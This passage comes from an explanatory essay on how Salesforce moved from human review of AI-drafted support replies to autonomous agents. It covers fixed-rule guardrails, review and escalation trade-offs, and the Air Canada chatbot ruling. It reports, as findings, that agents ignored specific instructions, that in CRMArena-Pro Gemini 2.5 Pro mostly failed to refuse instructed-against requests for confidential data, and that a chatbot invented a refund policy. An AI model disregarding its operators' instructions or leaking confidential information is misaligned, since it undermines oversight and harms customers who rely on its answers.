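After Shih left, Salesforce began to rely less on the model for tasks with several steps. In October 2025 Salesforce (2025) introduced Agent Script, a language in which a company can write out what its AI agent must do and in what order. Two months later Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*, reported a change of mood inside the company. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, she blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions. Salesforce objected that talk of lost trust was an oversimplification, as Morgan reported in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*

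Salesforce says that agents that leave every decision to a language model hit a "reliability ceiling," because each additional step is another chance to lose track of the context. For example, a hypothetical agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete a ten-step task without an error only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Agents also went back to steps the customer had already finished, because nothing recorded that those steps were done.

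Since February 2026 Salesforce has offered all its clients a design in which a language model works out what the customer wants and ordinary software then carries out the critical actions. The software uses what Salesforce calls "deterministic logic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result. Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* contrasts this with writing "always" or "never" into a prompt and hoping that the agent follows the instruction.

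In one part of CRMArena-Pro, Huang and colleagues at the company had already tested agents that were explicitly instructed to refuse requests for confidential information. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer on the ordinary tasks, refused only 24% of such requests when each came as a single message. Without the instruction, it refused almost none.

In July 2024, Shih described customers' business processes as grounding for the model. In the newer design, software enforces the most important parts of those processes regardless of what the model writes.

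For the online shop, a fixed rule could compare the purchase date with today's date and block any refund after day fourteen. The model could still misunderstand a customer and record an opened box as unopened, or describe the policy wrongly in a chat where nobody asks for a refund. If the administrator who wrote the rule copied the 2021 policy, the software will allow refunds for thirty days every time.

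## Where people still have to check the output

A fixed rule can block a refund, but it can't determine whether a sentence about the refund policy is true. In Salesforce's first generative products for customer service, a support employee checked the accuracy of the model's draft before the customer saw it. The industry calls this a human in the loop, meaning that a person checks or approves AI output before it takes effect.

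Benioff and Salesforce promised human review more firmly than Shih did. In June 2023 Alan Murray, the chief executive of Fortune, asked Benioff about ChatGPT's disregard for facts. Benioff replied that "we" had not solved the problem and were not going to, which was why a person had to stay in the loop. Gordon and Murray, in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says we’re not going to stop A.I*, quote him as adding that there was "always somebody involved before they push the send button". Salesforce also told industry analysts that a live person would review anything the AI wrote before it went to a customer, according to Futurum Group's *Managing the Challenges of Using the Contact Center Agent*.

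Shih described products in which a person approved every output, but she set no rule requiring this in TIME's 2023 profile, *Clara Shih*, or in her 2024 interviews with CXOTalk, Fortune and McKinsey. She came closest to a principle when she told McKinsey that humans are "always at the helm, supervising, collaborating, and calling the shots". That is a weaker promise than Benioff's, since a manager can supervise employees without reading each of their emails. She was also talking about AIs that work with other AIs so that people can get more done, and approving every message would defeat that purpose.

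### From drafts to refunds

Shih thought companies should hand work to AI in stages, starting with suggested replies and case summaries. In this first stage the AI assists employees, so any mistake reaches an employee before it can reach a customer.

The name of Salesforce's assistant, Einstein Copilot, expressed the same idea. According to TubeGraph's machine-written summary of her March 2024 podcast interview, Shih said the company chose "Co-pilot" over "Autopilot" because it wanted to relieve people of tasks they disliked, not replace them. Salesforce also draws this contrast in *How we’re combining human and machine intelligence for the AI era*.

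The podcast then covered AI that acts as well as writes. A copilot could start a return and send the customer a shipping label, but only if an administrator had explicitly given it access to those procedures. According to TubeGraph's second summary, Shih advised starting with the "least harmful" actions. The example in the first summary is allowing look-ups before refunds. For the router maker, that would mean letting the AI read warranty records in the first month, issue return labels once that had gone well, and pay out money last. This orders actions by how much harm a mistake would do, which a company usually knows, though it may have no idea how often the model will make one.

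A look-up isn't always harmless, though. The online shop's invented thirty-day promise involved no action at all, and the customer relied on it anyway.

The hosts also asked her what percentage of support questions AI can answer, according to the chapter list for Unsupervised Learning's *Salesforce AI CEO Clara Shih on Future of Slack* (2024). Neither summary gives a figure, though a company planning its support team needs one to know how many questions will be left for people.

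Shih told CXOTalk that under Salesforce's acceptable use policy, a chatbot or voice agent talking to a company's customers must identify itself as an AI. She said Salesforce believed in this "very strongly" and that it was not a technical limitation. Customers who know they are talking to software can ask for a person or check the answer elsewhere, but they still can't tell which answers need checking.

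Salesforce used Gucci to showcase its early approach. Shih said a Salesforce team spent two weeks at Gucci's service centre on the US East Coast, collecting feedback from staff at the end of each day and changing the prototype immediately. According to Futurum Group, the companies in Salesforce's pilots gave the AI's drafts only to more experienced employees, who could quickly see whether an answer was right.

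Salesforce claimed that the model had hallucinated roughly twice in thousands of responses. That would be far below the hypothetical 5.8% error rate in the router example, but the company published no method with the number. If the count came from employees reviewing drafts, it leaves out any errors they missed.

### July 2024: the AI answers the customer

SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce introduces autonomous AI customer service agent powered by Einstein* (2024) reports that on 17 July 2024 Salesforce began a pilot of Einstein Service Agent, which it called its first fully autonomous AI agent. Shih had already announced it on the Fortune stage. She called it a continuation of the copilot that could carry out a chain of steps. It would handle the easier cases and leave the complex ones to staff.

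Customers now received the model's replies directly, and people no longer reviewed them before they were sent. Instead, the AI escalated a conversation to a person if it met certain conditions. Salesforce said in its launch announcement that each company would set those conditions, and gave two examples. A life insurer could have the agent hand over any conversation in which it detects language about "loss" or "death". A shop that accepts returns for thirty days could have the agent suggest that a human colleague make an exception for a loyal customer who asks on day thirty-two.

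The product soon became part of Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, which launched in September 2024. When an Agentforce agent hands over a conversation, it gives the employee a summary, the customer's details and a recommended next step, according to insideHPC's *Salesforce Unveils Agentforce* (2024). The employee is therefore still reading AI output, and a mistake in the summary could mislead them as they try to put things right.

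Shih welcomed the move to AI agents. "We're going from content generation and analysis to automating actions," she said in an article on Salesforce's website. CMSWire quotes her describing agents as digital colleagues that "can take action without human intervention".

The company had changed its position quickly. Only about six months before the launch, Benioff had told Bloomberg that the technology was "all about augmentation" and worked as long as a human stayed in the loop, because language models "lie pretty bad". Mitchell (2024), in *Salesforce Goes All-In on GenAI In Customer Service*, presented that remark alongside an analyst's description of the launch as a shift "from humans in the loop to humans at the helm". Another analyst warned in the same article that the risk of giving out wrong information is most apparent in the contact centre.

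Salesforce justified the shift by the volume of AI output. In its article on human and machine intelligence, the company said that reviewing every output was "sometimes just not realistic", so people should control the system as a whole. They write the prompts that shape millions of answers and watch the audit trail, which can raise an alert after a certain number of "thumbs down" ratings or show how often employees rewrite drafts. These controls can reveal that answers about one router are going wrong, but only after some customers have received them. And when no employee reviews the drafts, there are no rewrites to track.

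Salesforce's own research gave reasons for caution. For *Building Trust in AI Needs a Human Touch*, its researchers collected more than 1,000 possible uses of generative AI at Dreamforce and interviewed 30 buyers, administrators and users. Of the 90 uses that came up in one session, only two suited full autonomy. The researchers recommended more human involvement when the output is for people outside the company, is a final product or depends on very recent information. A reply to a customer always meets the first two conditions, and often the third. But participants mostly wanted close human involvement "at least" while they built up trust, so companies could relax it later. To decide when, a company needs to know the AI's error rate, which the launch announcement didn't include.

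### How much does a reviewer catch?

In the router example, the grounded model gets 58 of 1,000 replies wrong. If a reviewer reads every draft and catches 80% of the errors, about 12 wrong replies still go out. That is a large improvement, but the reviewer also has to read the 942 correct drafts. At one minute per draft, the review takes almost seventeen hours, or about twenty-two minutes for each error caught.

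The reviewer's 80% catch rate is also unlikely to stay fixed. If a better model halves the errors to 29, the reviewer will see a bad draft only once in every 34 and may relax. If they then catch only 60% of the errors, about 12 wrong replies will still go out, the same as before. A reviewer who wrongly "corrects" 1% of the good drafts also adds about nine new errors.

Futurum Group's analyst said of the pilots that it can be "too easy to simply accept" a draft, because support staff work against the clock and may not know every product or policy. He added that if a company trains later models on the replies its staff approved, an error that one tired employee approved can become part of the model, which may then answer customers with nobody checking. He recommended that more senior people review the logs frequently.

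Experiments outside Salesforce suggest that the worry is justified. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it, though they were skilled and had the necessary facts in front of them. But they were using AI to solve a problem, and checking a finished draft against an article ought to be easier.

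*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, examines a tool closer to Shih's product. The tool suggested replies to customer support employees, who were free to ignore them. The study covered more than 5,000 employees, of whom about 1,600 had the tool. On average, those with the tool resolved about 15% more issues per hour, in line with the savings Shih reported. Newer and less skilled employees improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled gained a little speed, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Salesforce's pilot customers sensibly chose their reviewers from this second group, which gains least from having drafts. A company that wants both the time savings and the careful checking may have to get them from different employees.

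Escalation needs much less labour, but it depends on the system detecting its own failures. In the router example, the search fails for 100 of the 1,000 questions. Suppose the system detects 80 of those failures and hands them to staff, along with 120 other conversations that the company's rules require it to escalate. If staff answer all 200 correctly, about 24 customers get a wrong answer from the AI. That is twice as many as with full review, but staff handle only a fifth of the conversations. If the system detects only 20 of the failures and hands over 180 other conversations, staff have the same workload, but about 46 customers get a wrong answer.

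Customers won't necessarily help catch errors. People ask for a human when a bot is obviously useless, but someone who gets a clear, pleasant answer has no reason to, even if the answer is wrong.

### The Air Canada case

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline didn't actually accept claims after travel, and the chatbot's reply included a link to the page that explained this. Moffatt flew and then applied for the discount, which the airline refused.

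In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled for the passenger in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and awarded C$650.88 in damages. It rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

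The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't address how a company and its software supplier should divide the cost of a mistake. But a link to the correct source did not protect the airline, so a company with a grounded system can't count on citations to shift the job of checking to its customers. By the same reasoning, the online shop would have had trouble refusing the return of those headphones on day twenty-five.

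Under a rule like the one in Salesforce's life insurer example, published five months later, the airline would have sent every customer who mentioned a death to an employee, including Moffatt. But someone has to think of each such rule in advance, and the airline might just as easily have treated bereavement fares as a simple policy question.

### Who will be able to review

By August 2026 Shih had watched AI agents take over much of the work around her at Meta. In Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, she said that in areas such as marketing and distribution, agents reduced work that had taken ten steps and ten days to minutes. She added that people were still involved, with "experts reviewing the final output". This is closer to Benioff's 2023 position than anything she said in interviews while at Salesforce, although she was describing work inside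 Meta, not replies to customers.

Shih also said that to use AI well, a person needs enough experience in the field to give it the right context and then "review and critique and refine" the result. She said companies don't want junior people who can't tell good output from bad and simply pass the AI's answer along. She estimated that about one in five corporate roles consists of preparing something for a colleague, such as a brief or a slide deck, and thought these jobs were especially vulnerable. The salesperson or lawyer responsible for the result may find it faster to ask an AI, but must then find the mistakes without a colleague who might have caught some of them.

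Her view of support jobs had changed more. In 2023 she told TIME that AI would ease workers' load, since no team felt it had too little to do. In 2024 her favourite example was Gucci, where an employee who had dealt with a broken suitcase handle could then discuss the handbag in the customer's online basket. Platformer's Casey Newton asked her about Benioff's statement that Agentforce had let Salesforce reduce its support staff from around 9,000 to 5,000. Shih said she had believed that automating routine tasks would free support staff to solve complex problems and build relationships. She said this had been "a little true, but primarily not been true". She now put customer service among the occupations where AI automates so many tasks that it displaces workers.

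Shih had contributed to the trend by taking down entry-level job postings at Meta, because she could use AI instead and was under pressure to deliver quickly. She expected the damage to spread from new graduates to people three or four years out of university.

This is hard to reconcile with Shih's point about reviewers, though she didn't connect the two. An employee who can see at a glance that a draft describes the wrong router has usually answered hundreds of questions about routers. Most of those were easy questions, which an agent like Einstein Service Agent now handles. A new employee who receives only escalated cases starts with angry customers and faults that no article covers. Each company also has a reason to leave the training to others, because it can save money on junior staff now and try to hire experienced reviewers later.

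However, some evidence suggests that AI that drafts for junior employees can teach them as well as replace them. In the study of support staff by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, newer employees with AI suggestions caught up with experienced colleagues faster, and they kept some of the improvement when outages made the suggestions unavailable. This supports the first stage of Shih's approach, since employees don't learn from an agent that answers customers directly. Her nonprofit now tries to fill part of the training gap by giving young people practice in setting up AI and judging its output, though only in one field. A router maker could do something similar by deliberately sending trainees some of the easy questions, although those customers would wait longer for a reply.
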